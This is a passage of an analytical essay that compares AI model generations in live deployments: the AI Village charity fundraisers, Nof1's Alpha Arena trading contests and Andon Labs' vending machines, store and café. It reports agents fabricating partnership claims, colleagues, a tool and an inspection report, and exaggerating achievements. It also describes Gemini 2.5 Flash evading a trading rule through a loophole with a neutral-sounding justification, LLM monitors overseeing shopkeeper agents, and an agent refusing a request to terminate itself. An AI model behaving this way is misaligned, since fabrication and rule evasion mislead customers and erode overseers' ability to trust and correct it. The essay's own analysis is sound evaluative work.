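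The agents' tendency to talk to other AIs, which Tekofsky treats as a habit, may partly be a response to the rules, which encouraged it. Contacting AIs needed no approval. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, posted during the campaign, Gemini 3.1 Pro explained that the agents needed approval for every unsolicited approach to humans, that several requests were still waiting, and that the team was meanwhile active on sites where AI agents were welcome. Binksmith says the test for approving a message to a person is whether it would be of substantial value to the recipient, and a request for money from a stranger will usually fail that test. On 14 April the organisers introduced a tool for submitting requests, but a bug lost all of that day's requests.

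The comparison post does not list the approval rule among the causes of the lower total, although the rule clearly contributed. The organisers had good reason to adopt it, because Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails in late 2025, most of them containing made-up claims about partnerships with charities or the popularity of a game. Part of the missing $1,474 may be money the agents would have raised by bothering people. The transcripts could be used to count the refused and delayed requests, but not to work out how much each would have raised.

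For the first twelve days, the agents believed that the 2025 team had raised only $232, a figure they had found on one agent's page. This belief could have made them complacent. They had raised about $300, or $37 per weekday, by the time the organisers corrected them on 14 April. Afterwards they raised $210, or $23 per weekday. Donations did not visibly speed up after the correction, but the new approval tool arrived the same day and may have slowed them.

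The choice of charity could have helped or hurt fundraising. Doctors Without Borders is better known to the general public, but many of the Village's followers may have cared more about GiveWell's recommendations. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 promoted the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone replied to warn the agents about spam and noted that they had not explained how the charity related to effective altruism.

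It is tempting to correct for unequal effort by dividing the money by the hours worked. The site counts hours of running time, as AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) shows by listing 20 hours for a five-day week, so each figure has to be multiplied by four agents:

$$\frac{\$1984}{4 \times 66} \approx \$7.52 \qquad \frac{\$510}{4 \times 68} \approx \$1.88$$

With the 93 hours on the goal page, the 2026 figure falls to $1.37 per hour. The newer agents then look four to five and a half times worse per hour, a gap about the same as before the correction or somewhat larger. This is unsurprising because running time was one of the few things that were roughly equal in the two years. Donors may respond more to how many days an appeal is open than to how many hours the agents work. The agents raised $52 per calendar day in 2025 and $22 in 2026, a gap of only 2.4 to 1. At the 2026 rate, a 38-day campaign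 would have raised about $840. None of these rates accounts for differences in audience, approval rule or charity, so none of them can be used to compare the models.

### More output and fewer stalls

Tekofsky thought the 2026 agents performed more impressively than the 2025 team. They produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. AI Digest's summary lists 29 campaign pages, two YouTube videos, two games and a collaborative poem that was to unlock at $500 in donations. The earlier team made much less, and some of its work never got past a Google Doc that nobody else could open.

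These figures count output, and the organisers give no matching count for 2025 and don't say how many people visited the pages. Output is also a poor measure of success for agents that can write without limit. Comments on ClawPrint have the highest count, but that doesn't make them the campaign's greatest achievement. Part of the increase may also come from the scaffold, which Binksmith says the team constantly tries to improve. By June 2026 the agents had a shared GitHub organisation for their code and a ready-made way of putting websites online.

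The praise also needs some discounting, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, which called the effort "genuinely impressive" in AI Digest's summary of the 2026 campaign, was one of the fundraisers. The page carries a warning that the summary may contain inaccuracies.

The agents probably did stall less in 2026, but this is Tekofsky's impression. GPT-4o kept pausing itself and GPT-4.1 kept looping, and Tekofsky says GPT-5.4 has neither problem. Researchers could check by counting pauses and repeated actions in the transcripts AI Digest has released, which cover more than a year. The only measure of reach that Tekofsky quantifies got worse. Sonnet 3.7 gained hundreds of Twitter followers in 2025, while GPT-5.4 barely reached ten.

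Weeks when old and new agents pursued the same goal side by side give better evidence that newer models work faster. Tekofsky reports that Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in a chess tournament in late 2025 while Sonnet 3.7 played 8, and that Opus 4.5 finished 18 exhibits for a digital museum while Sonnet 3.7 finished 8. The two agents had the same internet, the same organisers and nearly the same scaffold, although Sonnet 3.7 had several more months of notes.

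The newer agents were not obviously better at deciding what was worth doing. In 2025 the organisers had to urge the agents to stop writing documents and progress trackers. In 2026 GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history to see what everyone was doing, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing a mailbox. At the end it went through dozens of pages changing "are raising money" to "raised money". The agents could still get basic facts about themselves wrong in public. AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!*, an appeal the agents published in the second week, describes a team of 12 working on its first major project, but four agents were taking part and the Village had been pursuing goals for a year.

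### Whether model families have characters

Tekofsky also reports that each model family behaves in recognisable ways across generations. Sonnet models are very good at marketing. GPT models do badly on social media and find ways to avoid work. Gemini models tend to produce dark theories about their situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed despair soon after the 2025 fundraiser, and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a long list of discussion threads to avoid, to prevent "context collapse within the simulation".

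Tekofsky traced that list to a mundane note. Gemini had noticed that agents on a social network were repeating themselves and had marked the threads to avoid wasting time on them. When it later condensed its notes to save space, it described the threads as a threat to its sanity. The exaggeration came from the model, but the Village's memory system created the occasion for it, and the rewritten note shaped what Gemini did afterwards. Another copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro might have condensed the same note harmlessly.

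With one copy of each model, coincidences are easy to mistake for traits. Suppose an observer is alert to 20 possible quirks, and each appears by luck in one agent out of five, whatever its family. The chance that a given quirk shows up in both the old and the new member of a family is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Across three families the observer should expect

$$3 \times 20 \times 0.04 = 2.4$$

apparent family traits without any real inheritance. The real number of candidates is probably larger, because nobody wrote down in advance what would count. The social media failures of the GPT models, for example, are quite different events. Reddit banned o1 as a bot, and GPT-5.4 simply failed to attract followers.

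The sum undervalues traits that appeared in several models over many goals. Both o3 and GPT-5 spent weeks on spreadsheets instead of their assigned work, and several Claude agents exaggerated their achievements. Developers also reuse data and methods between generations, so newer models probably inherit some traits. But the Village's agents read one another's messages, so two agents with the same habit may not be independent cases, and the organisers give Gemini models extra instructions. Tekofsky's review of 2025 also noted that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of abandoning goals, and that Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks without distress. If a trait can disappear in one release and return in another form in the next, it is not much use for predicting what the next model will do.

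For four months, the organisers ran a second Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold, based on Anthropic's programming agent, and noticed no major difference in competence from the original. Binksmith reports this partial check as evidence about the scaffold. Running two or three copies of each model in the same scaffold, with separate memories, would provide similar evidence about character.

### A first fundraiser happens only once

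Tekofsky calls the Village a field experiment and compares it to doing anthropology in a real village, watching what the inhabitants do and what culture develops. *My pitch for the AI Village*, whose author gave the project $100,000, had called it a "qualitative benchmark" for what agents can and tend to do. Anthropology is the better description of the fundraisers, because someone had to read Gemini's old notes to discover how it came by its theory, which the donation totals would not have revealed.

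The comparison with anthropology is limited because the organisers control things that anthropologists usually do not. They chose the agents' goals, replaced three of the four agents and decided which messages the agents could send. They also keep a complete record, so they could have held more constant than they did. They have already repeated one goal under altered conditions, a week of video games that did not depend on the public or on novelty. In the original week, the agents copied one another's successes. When the organisers re-ran it without letting the agents share information, each agent stuck with the first game it tried.

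Tekofsky is right that the first AI fundraiser cannot happen again, but this weakens the comparison between 2025 and 2026 more than it would weaken later ones. Most of the novelty is now gone, the chat is closed, and the approval rule is in place. Comparing a third fundraiser under the 2026 rules with the second would therefore be much fairer than comparing the second with the first. AI Digest's list of posts includes no such repeat, and the Village has changed again since the second fundraiser. According to its newsletter, it now runs eight hours a day.

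The closest thing to another repeat is a pair of in-person events. In AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), the agents brought about 25 people to a park in San Francisco after 33 days. In June 2026, newer agents in AI Digest's *Organise an event!* drew 15 people to a venue in the same city. Attendance fell, as donations had, but the newer agents had six days to find guests and were given a looser goal. One of them, Anthropic's Fable 5, missed the event because of a US export-control directive.

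## Trading with real money: the seasons of Alpha Arena

The AI Village's donors could give money because they were fond of the agents. Trading results don't depend on such sympathy, and a trading account gives an exact score at any moment. Nof1, a start-up that wants to build AI models for trading, used such accounts to compare language models in public. Its competition, Alpha Arena, ran twice in late 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's entries moved to a new model generation between the two seasons. But over a few weeks, the scores depend so heavily on luck that they are weak evidence of which model trades better.

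### Season 1: six models and six cryptocurrencies

Season 1 ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, six models each received $10,000. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1 were from China, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were from the United States. The models traded perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that let a trader bet on an asset's price rising or falling without owning the asset. They could also use leverage, which means taking a position larger than the money put up for it and increases gains and losses proportionally.

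Every two to three minutes, a simple scaffold sent each model the same instructions and market data, along with the state of its own account. The data consisted of prices, trading volumes and technical indicators for six cryptocurrencies, with no news. The model could open, hold or close a position. For each new position, it chose the size and leverage, stated its confidence and wrote an exit plan with a price at which to take the profit, a price at which to cut the loss, and a condition that would void the plan. It had no tools and no history of its earlier decisions, and nobody intervened in the trading.

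In one of Claude's trades, leverage turned a rise of less than 3% in the price of bitcoin into a gain of 18% of the account. On 19 October, with $10,259 in its account, Claude bought contracts for 0.62 bitcoin, worth about $67,000. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes it reconsidered the position 443 times and held it each time. The position closed automatically when bitcoin reached Claude's target of $111,000, for a profit of about $1,840. By then Claude was up 23% overall, but it finished the season down 31%.

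Reports of the final balances differ. The first column below is calculated from the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. The second comes from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which attributes its figures to Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang.

| Model | Balance from Protos | Balance from ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
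| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

GPT-5 lost either 63% or 59%, and the larger loss is almost certainly the final one. *Alibaba's Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models* (Malik, 2025) relays a loss of 62.66% from the South China Morning Post, and Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* cites the organisers for a loss of more than 62%. ForkLog notes that the competition's website showed worse figures than its own. Its list may date from shortly before the close, when the American models still had open positions, but that is a guess. GPT-5 came last either way. The six models together lost 28% of their money, based on Protos' figures.

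### Season 1.5: stocks and four contests at once

The second round, which Nof1 called season 1.5, ran from 20 November to 3 December 2025 and changed almost everything about the setup. The models now traded US technology stocks. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) specifies that these were synthetic tokens that track share prices. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) describes four parallel contests. New Baseline gave the models news, memory and a way to learn from their own results. Monk Mode emphasized preserving capital. In Situational Awareness, each model could see its rivals' results and its own rank. Max Leverage required high leverage in every trade. Eight models each received $10,000 per contest, for a total of $320,000.

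Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Qwen3-Max returned unchanged. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro replaced their predecessors, and Kimi K2 Thinking and an anonymous "mystery model" joined. The mystery model turned out to be Grok 4.20, which xAI had not yet released.

Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that the accounts lost about a third of their capital and only 6 of the 32 made a profit. Grok 4.20 came first with an average return of 12.11%. GPT-5.1 came second despite losing money. Aigazine's standings from shortly after the close list it at $8,912.

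It is unclear whether Grok 4.20 was skilled or lucky. *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading* (Gairola, 2026) cites a post on X saying that the model's accounts took four of the top six places. If the 32 accounts were independent and no model had any skill, a given model would do this about once in 2,400 tries. But four accounts run by the same model will often hold the same stocks, and if their returns moved completely together, the chance would be one in eight. Most of the profit also came from one contest, Situational Awareness, where Sina puts Grok 4.20's return at 34.59%. That leaves an average of about 4.6% for the other three contests.

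Still, Grok 4.20's result is better evidence about a model upgrade than any comparison between the two seasons, because the older Grok 4 traded the same stocks at the same time in the same four contests. Grok 4.20 was the only model to make an overall profit, and it beat Grok 4 by more than 12 points. This is a single comparison over two weeks, and the result may not hold in another period.

Season 2 has not run. During season 1, Nof1 wrote that its plans for season 2 were nearly final. In May 2026 SUI Group, an investment company that co-led a $15 million funding round for Nof1, still described season 2 as a plan, and Sina's later overview lists it as not yet started. Nof1 intends to develop its own models for the season and give them web search, more time to reason and the ability to carry out several steps. This would make season 2 a poor way to compare successive generations of general-purpose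 models, though it might test Nof1's trading system well.

### From last place to second

GPT-5 finished last of six in season 1 with a 63% loss, and GPT-5.1 finished second of eight in season 1.5 with an 11% loss. Much besides the model changed between the seasons, so the improvement may not be due to the newer model.

| What changed | GPT-5 in season 1 | GPT-5.1 in season 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Six cryptocurrencies | US technology stocks, as tokens |
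| Information | Prices, volumes and technical indicators | Also news and company data |
| Memory | No record of earlier decisions | Memory and a way to review results |
| Instructions | One version | Four versions |
| Score | One account | Average of four accounts |
| Rivals | Five | Seven |
| Period | 17 days in October and November | About two weeks in November and December |

Any of these changes could have improved or worsened the results. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested models live for 50 days in stock and prediction markets and found that strong performance in one market did not carry over to the other, so changing the assets alone might have changed the models' ranking. A total loss is also less likely when results are averaged across four accounts than when all the money is in one.

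These changes can greatly affect results even when the model stays the same. Qwen3-Max went from a 22% gain to a 40% loss, and DeepSeek v3.1 from a 5% gain to a 41% loss. Factors other than the model therefore lowered their results by about 63 and 45 points, while GPT's result rose by 52 points.

A season's conditions don't affect every model equally, because the same fall in prices can hurt one trader and help another, depending on which way each has bet. GPT-5.1 therefore doesn't deserve extra credit for improving in a season that was evidently harder for others. The winners of season 1 fell back and the loser recovered, which luck alone also tends to produce. Some model had to finish last in season 1, and if places were random, its successor would finish first or second of eight a quarter of the time.

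Instructions can matter as much as the season. *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student paper by Lu, compares two of DeepSeek's accounts. By 12 December, nine days after the official close, the New Baseline account had lost $5,053 and the Monk Mode account had gained $730. Both accounts used the same model and traded the same stocks over the same weeks, but the gap between them was 58 percentage points, larger than GPT's whole rise. There was only one account under each set of instructions, so we can't tell how much of the gap was luck.

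### How much of a return is luck

The following figures are an illustration and not an estimate for any of these models. Suppose an account has an annual volatility of 100%, meaning that its returns over a year have a standard deviation of 100%. If each day's return is independent of the others, the standard deviation grows with the square root of time, so over 17 days it is

$$\sigma_{17} = 100\% \times \sqrt{\frac{17}{365}} \approx 22\%$$

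The difference between two independent seasons then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times \sigma_{17} \approx 30\%$. GPT's rise of 52 points would be 1.7 standard deviations, which is somewhat unusual but proves little. Leverage increases both standard deviations. If the positions are worth three times the account, $\sigma_{17}$ becomes about 65% and the standard deviation of the difference about 92%, so a rise of 52 points is unremarkable. These figures are rough, because an account cannot lose much more than its full balance. Claude's bitcoin position alone was worth more than six times its account.

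How many seasons would show a true gain of 10 points from a better model? With $n$ independent seasons for each model, the usual standard (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain) requires

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{22}{10}\right)^2 \approx 75$$

Running 75 seasons of 17 days one after another would take three and a half years, and both models would be long obsolete by then. At three times the exposure, the number of seasons needed rises ninefold. Running many copies at once would save time, but copies in the same market share its ups and downs, so they are not independent. Having the old and new models trade side by side, as the two Groks did, is more efficient because whatever affects both equally cancels out.

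Season 1 was about as unstable as the illustration suggests. Protos reports that Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money by 27 October. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* reports that DeepSeek led on 31 October with a gain of 48%, ahead of Qwen with 31%. When the season closed three days later, DeepSeek's gain had shrunk to 5% and Qwen won.

In *Zero alpha*, the blogger magnusross (2025) simulated traders who bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. About 10% of them did as well as the best model had done by 27 October. With six random traders, the chance that at least one does this well is $1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%$ if their results are independent. So even doubling the money in nine days was weak evidence of skill. By the end, magnusross saw no sign that any model beat chance. Nof1 itself had warned that early successes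 might be luck.

Losses are a little easier to interpret, because a trader without skill still pays fees. In season 1, Qwen paid $1,654 in fees and Gemini paid $1,331, or 13% of its starting money. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 market competitions for AI models, and the median model made a profit in only two of them. That is reasonable evidence that current models lose money in such set-ups, and it doesn't depend on who won which season.

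### Habits show sooner than skill

Each account produces only one profit figure per season, but a model that decides every two to three minutes makes roughly 10,000 decisions in 17 days. Measures of how it trades can therefore become reliable much sooner than profit. In season 1, Gemini made 238 trades and Claude made 38. If trades were independent random events, these counts would have standard deviations of about 15 and 6, so one season is enough to show that Gemini traded more than Claude under those conditions.

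In Nof1's trial runs, the models' ranking changed from run to run, but their habits stayed consistent. Claude rarely bet on falling prices. Qwen took the largest positions and reported the highest confidence, though confidence seemed unrelated to results. Some habits also carried over between seasons. Azhang told Business Standard that in the latest run Claude still mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini would bet on falling ones and Qwen readily used large leverage. Gemini had moved to a new generation by then, so its habit may be common to Google's models.

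Other habits changed completely. Sina counts 43 trades by Qwen in season 1, and Business Standard counts 1,418 in a single contest of season 1.5. The two may count trades differently, but a thirtyfold increase in an unchanged model probably also reflects the new scaffold. Even an easily measured habit can depend partly on the prompt. In early trials of season 1, fees had consumed the models' small gains, so Nof1 rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer and larger trades. Small details also mattered. When the prompt listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, even though it explained the order.

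Two further measures would suit a competition like this: how often a model reverses itself, for example by switching from a bet on rising prices to a bet on falling ones within the hour, and how often it closes a position before any condition in its own exit plan has been met. The second measure compares the model's trades with rules it wrote itself, so it doesn't need a favourable market. Nof1 found that Gemini 2.5 Pro overrode its exit plans more often than the other models in trial runs, but gives no rates.

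A count of broken rules misses cases where a model evades a rule through a loophole, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in one trial. Nof1 had forbidden more than three "hold" decisions in a row. The model complained about the limit in its private reasoning, used a planning action to interrupt the sequence, gave a neutral justification for that action and went back to holding.

### Agent design against model

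Azhang says that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need sophisticated scaffolding to have a chance. He has an interest in this view, since Nof1 plans to sell tools for building trading agents, but Agent Market Arena, a separate live benchmark, lends it some support. The benchmark combined different agent designs with different models to separate the effect of the design from that of the model. The four designs were a single-agent baseline, two with different attitudes to risk, and one that reasons with the help of a memory. The five models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. The agents traded in live stock and cryptocurrency markets.

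In Agent Market Arena, the agent designs behaved very differently, from aggressive to cautious, while the choice of model contributed less to the variation in outcomes. This is partly because the researchers deliberately gave some of the designs different attitudes to risk. The models were also older than those in Alpha Arena, and a larger jump in capability might matter more. But when OpenAI's entry moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 between the two seasons of Alpha Arena, Nof1 also rewrote its scaffold, the factor that mattered more in Agent Market Arena.

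## From vending machines to a store and a café: when the task grows with the model

Nof1 changed the markets and the scaffold between its two seasons but kept the task of trading for profit. Andon Labs changed the type of business. It started with office vending machines, including the one at Anthropic, and in April 2026 opened a shop with human staff in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

### Seven vending machines in August 2025

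Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Six language models had run them, more than 500 people had used them, and total sales had passed $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, although Andon's staff regularly stepped in. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, but a human had to approve each purchase.

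Andon's staff read almost every exchange with customers. They could not also read all the agents' reasoning and messages to one another, so they used other language models as monitors. Some ran alongside the shopkeepers and looked for obvious misconduct in short, overlapping stretches of messages. These monitors often could not tell whether a statement was true, because the evidence was outside the stretch they saw, so Andon also periodically gave a reasoning model much longer pieces of the history. Andon also let the agents keep private notes, told them that nobody else could see these, and read them.

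Customers did much of the testing. On most days, people at each site tried several times to fool the agent. Andon accepted that this made the setting less realistic.

The agents were eager to please. One, running Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1 and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It cancelled happy-hour orders only after someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable. Andon found that reminding an agent of its profit goal often helped.

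Fabrication mostly served the same purpose. An agent on GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled Amazon shopping baskets, and when one of Andon's staff doubted this, it supplied the program's name and inputs. An agent on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, made up four members of a pricing team and a safety inspection report. In its reasoning, it noted that it had neither the names nor the document. Nearly all the deception Andon found was of this kind, so fabrication and giving in to customers may come from the same tendency.

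The third finding was that the agents' language escalated. While Andon's staff were slow to respond to refund requests, a "CEO" agent on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about a nuclear payment apocalypse and created many useless notes and tasks. Such language was usually strongest between agents. Andon saw no agent take similarly extreme actions.

These findings provide a baseline for the kinds of failure but not for how often they occur. Andon gave no failure rates, and although it named the model in its examples, they involve only three of the six models.

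### A shop with staff and a café with permits

Eight months later, Andon considered vending machines too easy for the best models and "decided to make it harder," as it wrote in a launch post excerpted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop, Andon Market, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which draws on the New York Times, reports that the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the rent was $7,500 a month.

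The agent found contractors, designed a logo, chose the stock and hired two clerks at $22 to $24 an hour. Andon formally employs the clerks and guarantees their pay. Customers buy things by picking up a telephone and talking to the agent. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* says this isn't technically necessary, but Andon wants people to experience it.

The agent made some familiar mistakes and some new ones. According to Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026), it told callers that it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, although the shop sells no tea. It kept ordering candles. It also bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and put them on sale. Its scheduling errors closed the shop for several days.

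The agent also forgot its own attendance policy. One clerk was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Andon eventually asked the agent to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the clerk was still a good fit. The agent recommended dismissal, and Andon's staff carried it out. LobsterBlog, relaying TIME magazine, adds that the agent first proposed a formal warning and changed its mind only after a manager made clear that the desired outcome was dismissal. If so, the decision was largely Andon's. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had given warnings for months, while etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports 27 late arrivals without a warning. These accounts conflict unless they describe different workers.

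For the café, Andon wanted to "add European bureaucracy", as lukaspetersson wrote in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*. An agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, had a budget of about $21,000. Landymore (2026) describes in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* how Mona arranged electricity and internet access, advertised for baristas, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating.

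The agent was much worse at buying supplies. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's account of how it ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas objected, the agent suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 gloves and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and on some days it forgot to order bread in time. Hanna Petersson of Andon said the cause was the agent's limited context window, because it forgot earlier orders that no longer fitted. In Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*, the barista who put the surplus on display still called the agent a surprisingly good boss.

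### A new model in the store, but no comparison

Lukas Petersson, Andon's co-founder, said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that the company would change models as new ones came out. It seems to have done so within months. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) cites an Andon post about an incident in July, when the store was running on Claude Fable 5. In mid-August Stan still named Sonnet 4.6, possibly because the store launched with that model. There is no sign of a similar switch at the café, but press accounts of it name Gemini without giving a version.

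Andon does not appear to have published a comparison of the store before and after the change of model. The July incident suggests that at least one weakness remained after the change. An employee announced a half-hour delay and then opened the store 91 minutes late, and the agent recorded "no issue". But the new model presumably took over the old one's notes and lenient way of managing, which may partly explain the incident.

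Andon also replayed the dismissal scenario on seven models, according to News Anyway. This compares the models more fairly than the store's accounts do, because every model faces the same facts. But it tests only one decision and leaves out the preceding months, when a better manager might have dealt with the lateness.

### Why profit cannot be compared

A shop's daily profit is $mS - F$, where $S$ is sales, $m$ is the share of sales left after paying for the goods, and $F$ is the fixed cost per day. It breaks even when

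$$S = \frac{F}{m}$$

At Andon Market, rent is about $250 a day, and one clerk working eight hours at $23 an hour adds $184. If goods cost half their selling price, the store needs sales of $434 / 0.5 = $868 a day to break even. The agent estimated about $500, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Sales of $500 would cover rent and wages only if goods cost no more than about 13% of their selling price, so the agent may have left out some costs.

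The operator of a vending machine in someone else's office probably pays no rent and needs no clerk. The vending network's total sales up to August 2025 would not have covered two months' rent at the Union Street store. An agent could therefore lose money running the store even if the same skill would have made a profit from an office vending machine.

etailment reports that after five months, Andon Market had taken in about $20,000, or roughly $130 a day, and had a little over $60,000 left. Andon also owed Anthropic about $20,000 for the use of its models. Even if all the revenue went back into the budget, the store can't have spent more than about $60,000 from it. Five months' rent and the AI bill would use up $57,500 of that, leaving $2,500 for wages, stock and decorating. Andon must therefore be paying at least one of these bills from other funds, so the store's real loss is larger than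 the fall in its balance.

The café took in just over $5,700 in its first few weeks and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Andon's staff hoped that set-up costs explained much of the spending. But in November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. If the average purchase is $10, that is less than $100 a day, compared with over $200 at the start. The novelty has probably worn off, as it did for the AI Village's fundraisers, which would reduce sales under any model.

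Tuutti adds that on many days the café's AI bill matches or exceeds its revenue. A newer model that costs more to run could make better decisions and still increase the loss. Higher profit is not always an improvement either, since Petersson says more ruthless models earned more in Andon's tests. Nobody ran a similar store or café with a human manager and the same budget, so it is unclear how much of either loss the agent caused.

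### Following kinds of failure instead

Kinds of failure are easier to compare across businesses than profit is. A false statement is the same kind of failure whether the agent sells snacks or sandwiches. The table shows where four kinds of failure occurred.

| Kind of failure | Vending machines, 2025 | Andon Market, 2026 | Stockholm café, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Seen: a tool, four colleagues and an inspection report | Seen: an order for tea | Borderline: a permit sketch of a street the agent had never seen |
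| Over-ordering | Not reported; a human approved purchases | Seen: candles and toilet-seat covers | Seen: napkins, gloves and canned tomatoes |
| Giving in to customers | Seen: a $1 Cybertruck and $50,000 of credit | Customers bargain, but no results reported | Apparently not looked for; baristas serve the customers |
| Need for human rescue | Seen: regular intervention | Seen: labour rules and the attendance policy | Seen: baristas caught the egg mistake |

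The gaps mostly reflect differences between the businesses. None of these entries means that someone tested for the failure and did not see it. Over-ordering may only look new in 2026 because a small machine has little room for surplus stock and the human approving purchases could stop a foolish order. The agent in Anthropic's office had already bought too many metal cubes in early 2025, so the tendency is probably older than the store.

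Giving in to customers seems to disappear for the opposite reason. At the café, people buy coffee from a barista and have little chance to talk the agent into anything. The number of failures that observers can expect to see is

$$E = n \times p \times d$$

where $n$ is the number of occasions for the failure, $p$ the chance that the agent fails on each occasion and $d$ the chance that someone notices. Only $p$ describes the agent. If $n$ is close to zero, $E$ will be too, however gullible the agent is.

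Counting the attempts to make an agent fail would make a lack of failures informative, because even a year without a failure sets no limit on the failure rate if nobody tried. If an agent resists $n$ independent attempts without a failure, its true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Two attempts a day at each of seven machines would give 420 in a 30-day month, so a month without a failure would put the rate below about 0.7%.

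A clerk at the store told Sources that the most consistent thing customers do is ask the agent for discounts. Recording how often it agrees would give a rate to compare with later models. Researchers could measure the same rate at the vending machines, though office staff who enjoy breaking AI systems are tougher to deal with than passers-by.

The agent's leniency towards late employees may be the old eagerness to please, directed at staff instead of customers. Someone who counted only concessions to customers would miss it. But being generous about time off can also be good management, and the store's clerk praised the agent for it. Deciding whether the agent is still too eager to please therefore takes judgement as well as counting.

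The same behaviour can also be a failure in one setting and correct in another. In 2025 Andon saw no agent refuse to be shut down. Lichtenberg reports that in the run-up to a Fortune conference in June 2026, Andon's agent Vendo was buying supplies for the event when a member of the magazine's staff asked it to terminate itself, and it refused. The staff were trying to break the agent, and one that shut down for any customer who asked would be easy to sabotage. It would be more worrying if Vendo refused the same request from Andon, since that could be the start of resistance to human control.

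Every business needed human rescue, so that row can't show progress until someone counts the rescues. Andon has had to intervene several times because the store's agent overlooked labour rules, although Petersson says the agents run businesses without any human decision-maker. Some rescues are never logged. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the clerk Felix Carson as saying, "It's almost like I'm running the store." He sometimes ignores the agent's instructions to check the back room because he would have to leave the sales floor unattended. The agent also keeps mistaking an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it.

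Outsiders also have to help fix the agent's mistakes. The Stockholm police had to send back its first permit sketch, and suppliers received emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it wanted to undo an order. Willison argues that it is unethical to take up the time of people who never agreed to participate, and that humans should check messages that affect others. This is a strong objection to the way Andon ran the café, and such checks would also record the mistakes they stopped.

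### The lost baseline

Andon had a good reason to move on from vending machines. If an agent already handles 98 of 100 orders correctly, a better model can improve on only two of them. A store can also show whether an agent can manage people or obey labour law, which a vending machine hardly tests.

But the claim that vending had become too easy rests mainly on Andon's word, and it may hold only for machines that get few requests at a time. When about 25 Fortune journalists gave Vendo many requests at once, it lost track of orders, recorded purchases it had not made and bought everything in a rush the night before the conference. Petersson said this happened because the agent works well on a single task but gets overwhelmed by many in parallel.

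Andon lost its point of comparison when it moved to new businesses. The store differs from the vending machines in its model, stock, customers, costs and staff. The café differs from both and uses another developer's model. If the next model does better at the store, Andon can compare it only with a few months of trading, during which the model had already changed once.

Andon could have kept a baseline cheaply, because the old machines still exist. Sources reports that the one at Anthropic is still running and that OpenAI and xAI have machines too. Running each new model on one of these machines for a few weeks, with the old scaffold and a log of customers' attempts to fool it, would link the vending results to those from the store. Because the vending task is easy, it would show little improvement, but it could still reveal that a new model had become worse.

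## The same simulated business with successive models: Vending-Bench scores

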